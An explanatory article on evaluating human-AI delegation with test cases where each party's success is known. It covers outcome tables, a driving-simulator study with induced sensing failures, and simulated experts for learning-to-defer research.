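# Testing human-AI delegation with cases where each party's success or failure is known

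## What a paired test case is and what it can reveal

In human-AI delegation, a delegator assigns a task to either a person or an AI system, and the chosen party works on it alone. The delegator may be a person, a fixed rule or a trained model. People and AI systems do not always fail on the same tasks, so a delegator that can tell which tasks each party will fail should get better results than either party would by doing every task.

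Suppose a shop receives refund requests by email, and the manager either passes each one to a clerk or lets an AI system decide it and answer the customer. If the AI system wrongly refuses a refund, whether the manager chose badly depends on what the clerk would have done with the same email. If the clerk would have refused it too, the manager's choice made no difference to the outcome. The manager can't find this out from the shop's records, because they contain only the decision that was actually made.

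A paired test case is a task for which the tester knows, or has estimated, both the outcome if the human does it and the outcome if the AI does it. The tester can present a set of these tasks to a delegator, record who gets each one, and work out the result of every possible assignment, including those the delegator did not make.

### Delegating a task and taking advice

In delegation, the person decides whether to use the AI before seeing its output. If the shop manager reads the AI's draft decision before accepting or overruling it, she is taking advice, which needs a different test. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) treats the two as separate frameworks. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed both in the same people, at quiz tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. On one type of question, the players decided beforehand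 whether an AI teammate could answer by itself or had to stay muted. On the other type, they gave a first answer, saw two AI teammates' proposed answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

Delegation can produce only the human's answer or the AI's. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that an advised team can also settle on an answer neither party proposed, if the question has more than two possible answers. At the tournaments, at least one team member (human or AI) started with the right answer on 80.5% of the advised questions, so picking among the first answers could have got at most that share right. The final answers were right 81.4% of the time.

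Advice can also lead to a wrong final decision in a case that the human and the AI each judged correctly. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, reanalyzed seven clinical data sets in which clinicians made a judgment, saw an AI's judgment and then decided. In the spinal X-ray data, the final decision was right in 10 of the 14 cases where the clinician's first judgment and the AI's were both wrong, and wrong in 16 of the 177 cases where both were right. An advice experiment therefore has eight possible patterns of right and wrong (first human judgment, AI judgment, final decision), while a delegation test needs only four.

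### The four kinds of case

Sorting tasks by whether each party would succeed gives a two-by-two table. This layout is standard in machine learning for comparing pairs of models. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) takes it from work by Kuncheva and Whitaker in 2003. The version below replaces one model with a human and sorts 100 imaginary refund requests.

| | AI would succeed | AI would fail |
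|---|---|---|
| **Human would succeed** | both-succeed case: 60 | human-only case: 10 |
| **Human would fail** | AI-only case: 20 | both-fail case: 10 |

The clerk working alone gets 60 + 10 = 70 requests right, and the AI working alone gets 60 + 20 = 80. A hypothetical perfect delegator, which always picks a party that will succeed if there is one, gets 90 and misses only the requests that both parties fail. The worst possible delegator, which picks a party that will fail whenever there is one, still gets 60.

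The entire difference between 60 and 90 comes from the 30 cases where only the human or only the AI succeeds. When both would succeed or both would fail, a coin toss does as well as an expert manager, so the result is not evidence about the quality of the choice. Advice experiments have a similar limit. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that when a person's first decision agrees with the AI's advice, the final decision doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI.

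The delegator's result follows from an identity:

team success = share of both-succeed cases + (share of human-only cases × fraction of these sent to the human) + (share of AI-only cases × fraction of these sent to the AI)

Some possible delegators, applied to the 100 requests, come out as follows.

| Delegator | Human-only cases sent to the human (of 10) | AI-only cases sent to the AI (of 20) | Successes (of 100) |
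|---|---|---|---|
| Always the human | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| Always the AI | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Coin toss, on average | 5 | 10 | 75 |
| Wary of the AI | 7 | 12 | 79 |
| Perfect | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Worst possible | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The wary delegator gives the clerk 7 of the 10 human-only cases, where the clerk would succeed and the AI would fail. But it also gives the clerk 8 AI-only cases, so it gets fewer requests right than a manager who hands everything to the AI without reading it. A delegator beats the AI alone only if it sends the human more human-only cases than AI-only cases, and it beats the human alone only if it sends the AI more AI-only cases than human-only cases. Campagner and colleagues prove an equivalent pair of conditions for any procedure whose final answer never departs from a judgment that the human and AI share. Delegation always meets that requirement on yes-or-no questions.

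*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses a shorter form of the identity, written as the probability that both are correct plus the probability that they disagree times the probability of then selecting the correct one. The two forms are equivalent for yes-or-no questions, but the longer one is better for testing a delegator. A manager who always uses the AI selects the correct one in 20 of the 30 cases where only one party is correct, which looks respectable even though the manager never distinguishes between emails. The longer form shows that the manager chose correctly in 0 of the 10 cases where only the human was correct and all 20 where only the AI was.

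The share of work sent to the AI is even less informative. A delegator that sends the AI 50 of the 100 requests could score anywhere from 60 to 90, depending on which 50 it sends. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar example for advice. If an AI is right 66.7% of the time and people follow it 66.7% of the time, their accuracy could be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

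### Why two accuracy figures do not fix the table

A tester cannot work out how many cases of each type there are from the clerk's and the AI's success rates alone. With the clerk still succeeding in 70 of 100 cases and the AI in 80, let *x* be the number of both-fail cases. The clerk fails 30 times, so there are 30 − *x* AI-only cases. The AI fails 20 times, so there are 20 − *x* human-only cases. The remaining 50 + *x* are both-succeed cases. Any whole number *x* from 0 to 20 is consistent with the two success rates.

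At *x* = 0, the clerk and the AI never fail on the same request, so a perfect delegator would get all 100 right. At *x* = 20, the clerk fails on every request that the AI fails on. No human-only cases remain, so a perfect delegator gets 80 and the shop may as well let the AI do everything. Perfect delegation can therefore add anywhere from 0 to 20 successes while both accuracies stay the same.

What settles *x* is how far the failures coincide. If they were statistically independent, the clerk and the AI would fail together on 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of requests. The general formula, which Guo and colleagues use in their proof, adds a term for correlation:

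P(both fail) = *e*_H × *e*_A + *ρ* × √(*e*_H(1 − *e*_H) × *e*_A(1 − *e*_A))

Here *e*_H and *e*_A are the human's and the AI's error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. The 10 both-fail cases in the example give a *ρ* of about 0.22, because some requests, perhaps the badly written ones, are hard for both.

Real data vary in the same way. In the knee MRI data that Campagner and colleagues analyzed, clinicians were right 76% of the time and the AI 80%, and both were wrong in about 5% of judgments. In one of their endoscopy data sets, the accuracies were nearly the same, at 78% and 81%, but both were wrong in about 10%. The AI was simulated in both data sets, so its designers partly determined its errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) likewise finds that predictive accuracy alone does not guarantee a gain from collaboration, and that on a range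 of forecasting benchmarks, current models did not naturally have the error pattern needed for a gain.

### How close a real delegator can come

The perfect delegator sets an upper limit on performance that usually nobody could reach. For a yes-or-no question, a manager who knew what the clerk would decide, and whether the clerk would be right, would already know the answer and would need neither the clerk nor the AI. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* makes much the same objection to any scheme in which delegation depends on a full account of how every team member behaves, because the delegation system could then make the predictions without the team.

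Real delegators work from cues, which are pieces of information available before the choice that may predict who will fail. Suppose the manager can see only whether a request has a photograph attached, and that 8 of the human-only cases have one but only 4 of the AI-only cases do. Her best rule is to send requests with photographs to the clerk and the rest to the AI, which gives 60 + 8 + 16 = 84 successes. She falls short of 90 because of what she cannot see, so it would be unfair to count the difference against her judgment.

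A delegator that makes the best use of its cues should never, on average, do worse than the better party alone. This is because, as *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (2025) explains, a human who groups tasks into categories can match either party by always delegating or never delegating. A result below 80 in the shop therefore means that the manager is misusing her information or does not know how good the AI is.

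### What it means to know an outcome in advance

Testers use the phrase in three senses, which differ a good deal in strength.

The strongest evidence of whether each party would succeed or fail comes from fixing the outcome when designing the case. In *Compensating for Sensing Failures via Delegation in Human-AI Hybrid Systems*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2023) built a driving simulation with a simulated human driver and an automated one. For each driver separately, they chose a sensing restriction that either would or would not lead to a crash when that driver drove alone. These settings produce all four kinds of case: both drivers succeed, only the human succeeds, only the automated driver succeeds, or both fail. The drawback is that the cases include only failures the designers thought of.

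A tester can also measure outcomes in solo runs, where one party does the whole task alone. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 20 answers from an AI model and three to five from different people for each question in a large set, and took the most common answer on each side. This gives every question a definite label, but a label based on a small group's most common answer may be wrong for the particular person doing the task. On their test questions, the human majority was right 49.9% of the time and individual participants 43.5%.

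The weakest claim, and often the most honest one, is that a party will succeed with some probability. People have good and bad days, and an AI model may answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose the clerk would handle a request correctly with probability 0.6 and the AI with probability 0.8. The AI is the better choice, but if the tester runs each of them once and their results are independent, there is a 12% chance (0.6 × 0.2) that the clerk succeeds and the AI fails. The request then enters the test set as a human-only case, and a delegator that sensibly sends it to the AI loses a mark.

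Single runs also overstate the best success rate a delegator could achieve. A perfect delegator scored on single runs succeeds whenever at least one party's run succeeded. For this request, that happens 92% of the time, but no choice made before the runs could have more than an 80% chance of success. If each case instead records each party's probability of success, the best choice is the party with the higher probability, and the team's expected success rate is the chosen party's probability averaged over all cases.

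Researchers can estimate those chances from repeated runs or, less reliably, from the AI's confidence scores. Xu and colleagues used a curve fitted on separate questions to convert the AI's stated confidence into a probability of being right. On their three sets of deception-detection questions, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

### What has no place in the table

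The table records each outcome only as a success or a failure. Fuchs and colleagues deliberately accept this limit and look at overall success or critical failure instead of the quality of individual actions. This suits collisions, but it suits the shop less well, because a clerk may grant the right refund in a rude email.

Labeling results only as success or failure also treats all failures as equally bad and all successes as equally cheap. Refusing a valid claim for a faulty heater is worse than overpaying on a pair of socks, and the clerk's time costs more than the AI's. If the scoring includes costs, even cases where both parties succeed can distinguish a good delegator from a wasteful one, who chooses the more expensive party when the cheaper one would also have succeeded. In the quiz that Gor and colleagues ran, a correct answer on the questions open to delegation earned 10 points,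 while a wrong one given too early lost 5 and shut the whole team out of the question. An AI that stayed silent and one that answered wrongly too early both failed, but with different consequences. These differences belong in the scoring rule, which can weight each case.

Paired test cases are harder to use when the human and the AI share a task, because neither produces the outcome alone. The simulated cars, for example, could pass from one driver to the other mid-journey. In one condition that Xu and colleagues tested, an AI model broke each question into about nine parts on average, passed roughly a fifth of them to people and assembled the final answer. This procedure produced two correct answers on a handful of very hard exam questions that the AI and the unassisted people had all got wrong. Judged by solo runs, those two questions would have been both-fail cases, in which neither party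 would have succeeded if given the whole task.

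## Making the human and the AI fail on purpose in a simulator

In a simulator, a tester can decide who will fail before the delegator makes any choice. Fuchs and colleagues did this in their 2023 driving study by limiting what each simulated driver could detect. The delegator had to keep control with a driver who would not crash.

### Two drivers with the same skills

The study uses CARLO, a simulator that shows roads from above as flat shapes, with cars as rectangles. Drivers have no street images to interpret, so when one fails to see another car, the cause is a setting the tester chose.

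The "human" driver and the automated driver are both programs, and they use the same driving policy. Each follows a fixed route and can only speed up or slow down, with a top speed of 13.5 m/s (about 49 km/h) on straight roads and lower limits on turns. When a driver detects a car about to cross its route and has to give way, it slows down. Neither driver can steer badly or forget the rules, so a crash means the driver in control did not detect the other car in time.

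Fuchs and colleagues give the test car and another car routes that cross at a four-way intersection or a T-intersection. If the test car doesn't slow down, the two reach the crossing point together. The other cars avoid one another but ignore the test car, so it has to avoid them.

Because both drivers share one policy, the cause of each crash is easy to identify, but the simulated human driver has very few human traits. When both drivers have the same type of restriction, a tester could swap the labels "human" and "AI" without changing the test. The settings imitate a driver who can't see through fog, but not one who is overconfident or slow to brake. Giving simulated people realistic errors requires other methods.

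### Four ways to hide a car

Each driver can detect cars within a set distance ahead, behind and to each side. Four controls lower the probability of detecting a car in that region.

The simplest way to cause a failure is a mask, a rectangle that blocks part of the region where a driver can detect other cars. If a mask covers half of another car, the probability of detecting that car falls by half. A small mask at the far edge of the region often has no effect on safety, because the other car emerges from behind it early enough to avoid a collision. A larger mask ahead of the driver leaves less time between detection and collision.

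Fog weakens detection gradually with distance. The tester chooses a distance *d*, in pixels, and the visibility *g* that should remain at that distance. Visibility at any distance *x* is then

f(x) = exp(−x/a), where a = −d / ln(g)

With *d* = 40 pixels and *g* = 0.5, *a* is 40 / 0.693, or about 58. Visibility halves every 40 pixels, to 0.5 at 40 pixels, 0.25 at 80 and 0.125 at 120. The tester can thicken the fog by lowering *g* or shortening *d*. With *g* = 0.2 and *d* still at 40 pixels, visibility at 80 pixels is 0.04.

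Fuchs and colleagues use this value twice. They draw the fog by mixing each pixel of the original image with a soft gray, in proportions f(x) and 1 − f(x). They weaken detection by multiplying its probability by the average visibility over the area the other car occupies. A car about 80 pixels away with half its area behind a mask would have a detection probability of roughly 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

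A low chance of detecting a car at any one moment is not enough to cause a crash. If the simulator randomly decides every tenth of a second whether the driver detects the car, a driver with a 0.25 chance each time has only about a 6% chance (0.75 to the power of 10) of missing it for a whole second. Moderate fog therefore delays detection without preventing it. A tester who wants a dependable crash needs fog thick enough to delay detection until slowing down no longer helps.

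Darkness works the same way, with black in place of gray, except that the area inside a headlight beam in front of the car keeps daytime visibility. The tester can shorten or narrow the beam.

The last control, color blindness, applies to the automated driver and simulates errors in machine vision, such as a system failing to recognize a stop sign because of a small sticker. The driver is less likely to detect another car the closer that car's color is to the one the tester selects. To make the color blindness harmless, the tester selects a color that no car on a crossing route has.

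Combined controls can interfere with each other. At a visibility of 0.25, fog turns a pure red car a grayish pink, with red, green and blue values of about 207, 143 and 143. Under the study's formula for color distance, the distance between that pink and pure red is nearly half the maximum. An automated driver blind to red may therefore have less trouble with the car's color in fog than in clear air. For a driver blind to gray, fog makes every distant car harder to recognize.

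### Choosing conditions from crash records

Fuchs and colleagues used US federal crash records to justify their choice of conditions. For 2016 to 2020, they found 39,690 injury-only crashes in fog or similar weather, 18,911 of them also in darkness. They found no comparable source on automated cars, which they attributed to companies protecting their data and to the small number of such cars in use. They instead took the automated driver's failures from research on sensors and machine vision.

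The human driver's failures in fog and darkness are based on records of real crashes, while the AI's color blindness is an analogy to weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated in vision systems. The crash records leave out foggy journeys that ended safely, so they can't show how likely a crash is in fog or what share of test cases should be foggy. Nearly half of the fog crashes happened in the dark, but none of the setups for which the study reports results combines fog with darkness.

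### Checking each setting with a solo run

Fuchs and colleagues gave each driver one harmless setting and one that makes it crash when driving alone. With masks on both drivers, the four combinations of settings have the following expected outcomes.

| Human driver | Automated driver | Expected outcome | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless mask | Harmless mask | Success whoever drives | Both-succeed |
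| Harmless mask | Crash-inducing mask | Success if the human drives | Human-only |
| Crash-inducing mask | Harmless mask | Success if the AI drives | AI-only |
| Crash-inducing mask | Crash-inducing mask | Crash whoever drives | Both-fail |

Four more setups keep these rows and change the restrictions. In two of them, fog or darkness determines the human's outcome and a mask determines the AI's. In the third, a mask determines the human's outcome and color blindness determines the AI's. The fourth puts both drivers in fog and also makes the AI color-blind. Two further setups repeat the fog and darkness tests but distort the delegator's view of the conditions, which brings the total to seven. In the fog setup, the human driver keeps a mask, but only one that caused no crash in clear weather, so any crash by the human driver is due to the fog.

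Running each party alone is worthwhile even when the tester has already programmed its errors, and an earlier experiment shows why. In *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation Between Error-Prone AI and Human Agents*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022) had two programs find their way from a start square to a goal on a grid with walls. The program standing in for a human chose moves from its memory of past games, giving more weight to recent and frequent experiences. The AI used Q-learning, a standard method for learning the value of each move by trial and error. On certain squares, a program could ignore what it had learned and step off the best route. In the first test, both programs did this with a probability of 0.25.

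The tester had made errors equally likely for both parties, but the human-like program still took longer to reach the goal in solo runs. It had explored less of the grid during training, so errors that pushed it off its usual route delayed it more. Only the solo runs revealed this difference. Giving both drivers the same policy, as in the driving study, avoids this problem.

### How the trained delegator performed

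The delegator in the driving study is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices by receiving a score for the results. At every time step, it receives both drivers' restricted views along with information such as the weather, the light and the distance to the goal. It then picks the driver for that step. The only score comes at the end of the drive:

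- if the car reaches the goal, 100 − steps − reversals
- if it does not, −100 − steps − reversals

A reversal is a change of driver that the delegator undoes within three consecutive steps. Successful drives usually took about 167 steps at the T-intersection and 125 at the four-way intersection, so even a good drive scored around −67 or −25, respectively.

Fuchs and colleagues count a collision as avoidable if the other driver would have got through. The trained delegator had no avoidable collisions in any of the seven setups, at either intersection, in human-only or AI-only cases. A delegator that picked a driver at random every 10 to 40 steps, tested only in the five setups without distortion, had up to 26 in a single combination of setup, intersection, kind of case and interval.

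The paper doesn't report how many drives each combination included, but the number can be worked out from the scores. In the mask setup at the four-way intersection, the random delegator choosing every 15 steps had 18 avoidable collisions in human-only cases and an average score of −82.0. Successful drives there scored −25 and crashes scored −184. An average of −82 means that about 36% of the drives crashed, and 18 is 36% of 50. The same calculation gives roughly 50 drives for many of the other combinations.

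The count of 26 crashes appears in 18 of the 140 combinations, and no combination has a higher count. In some of those 18, the average score implies fewer than 50 drives. In one, at the T-intersection, it implies about 45, with a crash rate close to 58%. A test that stopped as soon as more than half of 50 planned drives had crashed would produce this pattern. If so, the count could not exceed 26, and the crash rate is the fairer way to compare delegators.

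Crash rates are also easier to interpret than the study's headline percentages. Fuchs and colleagues report improvements in average score of up to 127% at the T-intersection and 390% at the four-way intersection. These percentages depend on the arbitrary bonus of 100 for reaching the goal, so a bonus of 110 would change them even if every car drove exactly as before.

### Why some both-fail cases did not fail

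In both-fail cases, every drive should crash. They all did in the mask setup at the four-way intersection, where the average score was −184.0 with no spread. The penalty for failing accounts for 100 of those points and 84 steps account for the rest, so the crash apparently came at the same moment every time.

When the delegator's view of the fog was distorted at the T-intersection, the average score was very different, at −96.9. If crashes and successes scored about the same as in the other tests there, only a quarter of the drives ended in a crash. Fuchs and colleagues attribute this to timing, since failing to detect a car causes a crash only if both cars reach the crossing point together. The delegator may have switched drivers in ways that changed the car's speed, so that the two cars happened to miss each other.

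They treat distorted fog as the main exception, but seven of the 14 both-fail averages fall short of the average that crashing every time would give. The shares below are estimates based on the scores of ordinary crashes and successes at each intersection.

| Setup | Intersection | Average score | Estimated share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted fog, AI masked | T | −96.9 | 24% |
| Darkness, AI masked | Four-way | −118.4 | 59% |
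| Fog, AI masked | T | −144.6 | 66% |
| Distorted darkness, AI masked | Four-way | −146.6 | 75% |
| Fog, AI color-blind | T | −162.4 | 80% |
| Fog, AI color-blind | Four-way | −173.9 | 92% |
| Fog, AI masked | Four-way | −180.7 | 98% |

All seven involve fog or darkness. In the two setups without either, every both-fail drive appears to have crashed. Driver changes may have upset the timing in the other rows too, but the settings may also not always have produced the outcomes they were labelled with. In the last row, the average is about what a single success in 50 drives would produce, and the average number of driver changes rounds to 0.0. One driver therefore probably completed the whole drive under a setting that should have made it crash.

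The study gives no crash rates for its solo runs, so readers can't tell how much each explanation contributes. A tester could find out by running each driver alone many times under its crash-inducing setting, with small changes in when the cars arrive. If each driver always crashes alone but some delegated drives succeed, switching drivers is responsible for those successes. If a driver sometimes gets through alone, the tester should label the case with a probability of failure instead of "fail".

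### When control changes hands during the task

In solo runs, one driver stays in control throughout, but the trained delegator often changed drivers during a drive. In human-only cases in the darkness setup at the T-intersection, it averaged 14 lasting changes of driver and 3 reversals per drive, and had no avoidable collisions.

When control switches between the human and the AI more than a dozen times in a drive, it's hard to say that the delegator gave that drive to the human. The formula for team success in the previous section needs the fraction of human-only cases sent to the human, and that fraction has no clear meaning here. Avoiding the crash depends mainly on who is driving when the other car comes close enough to be a danger, so a delegator could leave the wrong driver in control for most of each drive and still avoid every crash.

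In the mask setup at the four-way intersection, the random delegator had only three avoidable collisions in human-only cases and one in AI-only cases when it chose every 10 steps, out of about 50 drives each. Because it chose often, it was likely to give the capable driver control before it was too late. With 40 steps between choices, it had 17 and 26 avoidable collisions, respectively. The numbers did not rise steadily in between, and Fuchs and colleagues suggest that results also depended on how the intervals lined up with the critical moment.

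Changing drivers can also worsen the result when both drivers would succeed alone. In the setup with fog for both drivers and a color-blind AI, the trained delegator averaged −93.4 in both-succeed cases at the T-intersection. Its 16.5 reversals per drive would lower the usual −67 only to about −84, so the remaining 10 points must come from drives that took longer or never reached the goal. Perhaps one driver begins to slow for another car, and the delegator then switches to the other driver, which has not yet detected that car and speeds up again.

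To test whom the delegator chooses, the tester can allow one choice before the drive and no changes afterward, so that the chosen driver's solo run gives the outcome. Testing handovers requires running them too. A 167-step drive with a choice every 40 steps has five decisions and 32 possible sequences of drivers, which a simulator can run in full. With a choice at every step, there are 2^167 sequences, too many to run. A practical compromise is to save the simulation's state just before the critical moment and continue from there once with each driver. This creates a new paired test case that starts from the car's actual speed and position.

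The grid experiment avoids much of the problem by defining errors one move at a time. Some squares cause errors only in the first program, some only in the second, and some in both. A tester therefore knows which program is less likely to err on every square, whoever made the earlier moves. Fuchs and colleagues tested this on 25 grids, adding error squares in stages until there were 14 of each type. When both programs had an error probability of 0.25, the trained delegator usually chose the safe program on squares where only one could err. They point out that choosing the error-prone program did no harm about three times in four, so the delegator had little evidence that the choice was poor. When the probabilities were 0.25 and 0.75, it almost always chose the more reliable program on squares where both could err. It outperformed random choice by up to 38% on their main measures.

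The weakness of this design is that an error only makes the route longer. The tester knows how good each choice was but not whether the whole task will succeed. The driving study's labels are meant to provide that missing information.

In *Optimizing Delegation in Collaborative Human-AI Hybrid Teams*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2024) reduced the number of handovers in a later version of the driving test. After the first choice, the delegator decides whether to switch drivers only when the car breaks a limit, such as by going too fast or getting too close to another vehicle. This is closer to how a supervisor might work, but it makes paired cases harder to prepare. A careless driver may trigger several further choices and a cautious one none, so two delegators given the same case can face different decisions.

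In some of those tests, the team reached about 187% of the better driver's solo performance. Part of the gain could come from assigning different drives to different drivers, and the solo runs would predict that part. Another part could come from drives that neither driver could finish alone, where each handled the hazard the other would miss. To separate these two sources, a tester would need to compare the team's result with the solo results on each drive.

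Handing over control is also easier in these simulations than in a car, because Fuchs and colleagues assume that both drivers stay alert and can take over whenever the delegator decides. A real person who has been looking away needs time to understand the traffic, and may fail after a late handover on a road they could easily have driven alone.

### Fifty drives or one drive repeated

In the mask setup at the four-way intersection, the scores did not vary within any of the four kinds of case. Under the trained delegator, for example, every human-only drive scored −25.0 and every AI-only drive scored −20.0. The simplest explanation is that each set of about 50 drives was one drive repeated.

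This changes how much the absence of avoidable collisions proves. If a delegator has no crashes in 50 drives that differ in relevant ways, a tester can be about 95% confident that its crash rate on drives of that sort is below 6%. Fifty copies of the same drive don't support that estimate. Some of the other setups vary more, especially those with fog, but Fuchs and colleagues trained and tested the delegator at the same two intersections. The delegator may have learned just what a few particular restrictions look like, and to find out, a tester would have to check separately which cues it uses to choose.

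A better set of cases would vary the starting positions, the other car's route and speed, and the strength of each restriction. Because timing matters so much, the tester would have to repeat the solo runs for every variation and relabel any case whose outcome changed. The tester should then report the number of distinct scenarios alongside the number of drives. The 2024 study provides some of this variation by including left turns, right turns and straight crossings, with two other vehicles on the road.

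Fuchs and colleagues suggest moving to more realistic simulators such as CARLA, and replaying real traffic events is another way to get more varied scenes. Greater realism alone would not ensure variety, because a detailed simulator can also repeat one drive 50 times. CARLO uses plain rectangles, so a tester can run thousands of different crossings with each driver alone, with little computation, before asking a delegator to choose between the drivers.

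## Giving simulated people realistic errors

The simulated human driver in the crash tests failed only when it could not detect another car. Real people also misjudge things they can see, and each person does so more often on some tasks than on others. To reproduce this pattern, a tester needs a better simulated expert, which is a program that makes decisions and errors in place of a human.

Most simulated experts come from research on learning to defer, in which researchers train a model to decide some cases itself and pass the rest to a person. The delegator is the part of the model that chooses who decides each case.

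### Why researchers simulate the people

A delegator that chooses among several people needs a data set with many decisions from each person and a record of who made each one. For the test items, the data set must also include every person's decision on every item. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, knew of only two suitable public data sets of real decisions. One has 4,374 chest X-rays with judgments from 22 experts. The other has 1,471 tweets that 170 online workers checked for hate speech and offensive language, with about 87 tweets per worker. If a worker gets 10% of those wrong, the delegator has about nine mistakes from which to learn a pattern.

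A simulated expert can judge a million items at very little cost. The tester also knows the expert's exact chance of error on each item, which nobody knows for a real person.

### Experts who know some classes and guess the rest

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, simulated a very simple expert who sorted small photographs into ten classes. The expert was always right on the first *k* classes and picked one of the ten labels at random for the rest. With *k* = 5 and equally common classes, the expert is right on 55% of photographs, because it labels the half in the first five classes correctly and guesses a tenth of the others correctly.

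The AI in this experiment was right on 90.47% of the test photographs when it worked alone. If it were equally accurate in every class, its errors would be independent of the expert's. With *k* = 5, both would then succeed in about 50% of cases, only the expert in 5%, only the AI in 41%, and neither in 4%.

The weakness is that the expert's skill depends on the correct answer. To know whether the expert will succeed, the delegator must work out whether the photograph belongs to one of the first five classes, which is a large part of the task. The shop manager's cues, such as whether a request has a photograph attached, are easier to see.

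Mozannar and Sontag also built an expert that labeled tweets as hate speech, offensive or neither. Its accuracy depended on a visible property of the tweet, which was whether a language model classified it as African-American English. In one version, the expert gave the correct label with probability 0.75 on those tweets and 0.9 on the others, and otherwise guessed. If a guess can be any of the three labels, the expert is right about 83% of the time at the 0.75 setting, so a tester should calculate the real error rate before filling in the table.

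In the version with equal settings for both groups, the expert's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets differed between the groups by only 0.03, and the AI's by 0.226. When a delegator chose between the expert and the AI by comparing their estimated confidence, the team's rate differed by 0.449, a gap that checking each party separately would not have revealed.

### A boundary with a known best answer

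*Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) treats each item as a point in space, placed by its features, and divides the space in two with a straight boundary. The human is always right on one side. On the other side, a second straight boundary separates the two possible answers, so a simple AI could always be right there.

Some pair of AI and delegator therefore makes no errors, so any failure that remains after training is avoidable. None of the earlier training methods that Mozannar and colleagues tried found a good pair. They also proved that, if a widely held assumption about computational difficulty is true, no efficient method is guaranteed to do much better than a coin toss on every problem of this kind, even when a perfect pair exists.

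A tester can make the simulated human's errors more realistic by having the human be right 95% of the time on one group of cases and 60% on the other. The AI's errors also need attention. Many learning-to-defer methods train the AI and the delegator together and don't penalize the AI for mistakes on items that go to the human. The AI may get worse at those items, so the number of cases that only the human gets right depends on the training method. To compare delegators on the same paired cases, the tester has to finish training the AI first and then keep it fixed.

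### A second model in place of the person

Madras and colleagues took another approach in 2018 by training a second model to act as the expert. It used the same kind of algorithm as the AI but had extra information, like a doctor who has examined the patient when the AI has only the file. The simulated expert's errors follow complicated patterns that nobody had to write by hand. Alves and colleagues describe this approach but reject it.

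Two models of the same kind, trained on mostly the same information, tend to fail on the same items. Alves and colleagues warn that the AI and the simulated expert may agree more often than an AI and a real person would. If so, the table would have too many cases where both succeed or both fail, and delegation would look less useful than it is.

### Errors that depend on each item

FiFAR, the data set that Alves and colleagues built, contains the decisions of 50 simulated fraud analysts. Each item is an application to open a bank account, and the analyst either accepts it or rejects it as fraud. The program starts from the correct answer and flips it with a probability that depends on the application:

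P(reject, if legitimate) = σ(β₀ − α*s*)

P(accept, if fraudulent) = σ(β₁ + α*s*)

*s* = (**w** · **x** + *w*_M × *M*) / √(**w** · **w** + *w*_M²)

The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) turns any number into a probability. The list **x** holds the application's features, and **w** holds the weight this analyst gives to each. For analysts who see a fraud score from an AI model, *M* is that score, rescaled, and *w*_M is the weight they give it. Dividing by the square root cancels the overall size of the weights, so α alone controls how much the analyst's errors vary between applications. The two β values set the base rates of the two kinds of error.

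A high *s* means the application looks honest to this analyst. With β₀ = −2, β₁ = −1 and α = 4, the chances of error are as follows.

| *s* | Rejects a legitimate application | Accepts a fraudulent one |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 31% | 10% |
| 0 | 12% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 4% | 55% |

An honest customer who looks suspicious is a hard case for this analyst, and a fraudster who looks suspicious is an easy one. This pattern of errors is closer to how people fail than the errors made by guessing at random on half the classes. If α is 0, every application of the same type carries the same risk of error. If α is very large, the analyst nearly always makes the same decision when given the same application again.

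In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) set these values for smaller teams of nine analysts. Most features have a 30% chance of getting a nonzero weight, and α is close to 4. The average error rate rises steadily with β, so a simple search can find the β that produces any chosen rate. They ran the search on one month of applications, and the rates could drift in later months as the applications changed.

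They also centered the analysts' average cost of errors on the AI's, because people who were much worse than the AI would add little. This is sensible for comparing delegators. Their method cut costs by an average of 8.4% relative to the alternatives, but a real fraud team may be much better or worse than its AI, so that figure doesn't predict what a bank would save.

FiFAR's analysts come in four groups. The standard analysts depend on the AI's score and, on average, twelve features. Compared with them, the other groups follow the AI's score more closely, use fewer features, or wrongly reject more older customers. Alves and colleagues compared distributing applications among the analysts at random with using a model trained to predict each analyst's errors. The costs below are for batches of 5,000 applications, with up to half going to people. A wrongful rejection counts as roughly a twentieth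 of a missed fraud.

| Analysts available | Cost, random distribution | Cost, using predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 731 | 777 |
| Follow the AI's score | 814 | 784 |
| Use few features | 764 | 737 |
| Unfair to older customers | 712 | 682 |

Predicting the analysts' errors made the results worse with standard analysts and better with the other three groups. Alves and colleagues suggest that those three groups are easier to model because their errors depend mainly on one feature or on only a few. A tester who had simulated only one group could have recommended the wrong method, so tests are worth repeating with several kinds of simulated expert.

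Alves and colleagues acknowledge that each feature in the formula can push an error rate in only one direction, so no simulated analyst can be good with middle-aged customers and poor with both the young and the old. They also say that researchers should prefer real human decisions when these are available.

### Hitting a chosen two-by-two table

FiFAR's formula controls how often an analyst errs but doesn't directly control how often the analyst and the AI err on the same application. In the 2024 study, Alves and colleagues generated the decisions, then counted how often one party was right and the other wrong, and found enough such cases for their purpose. A tester who wants particular numbers of these cases can set them directly.

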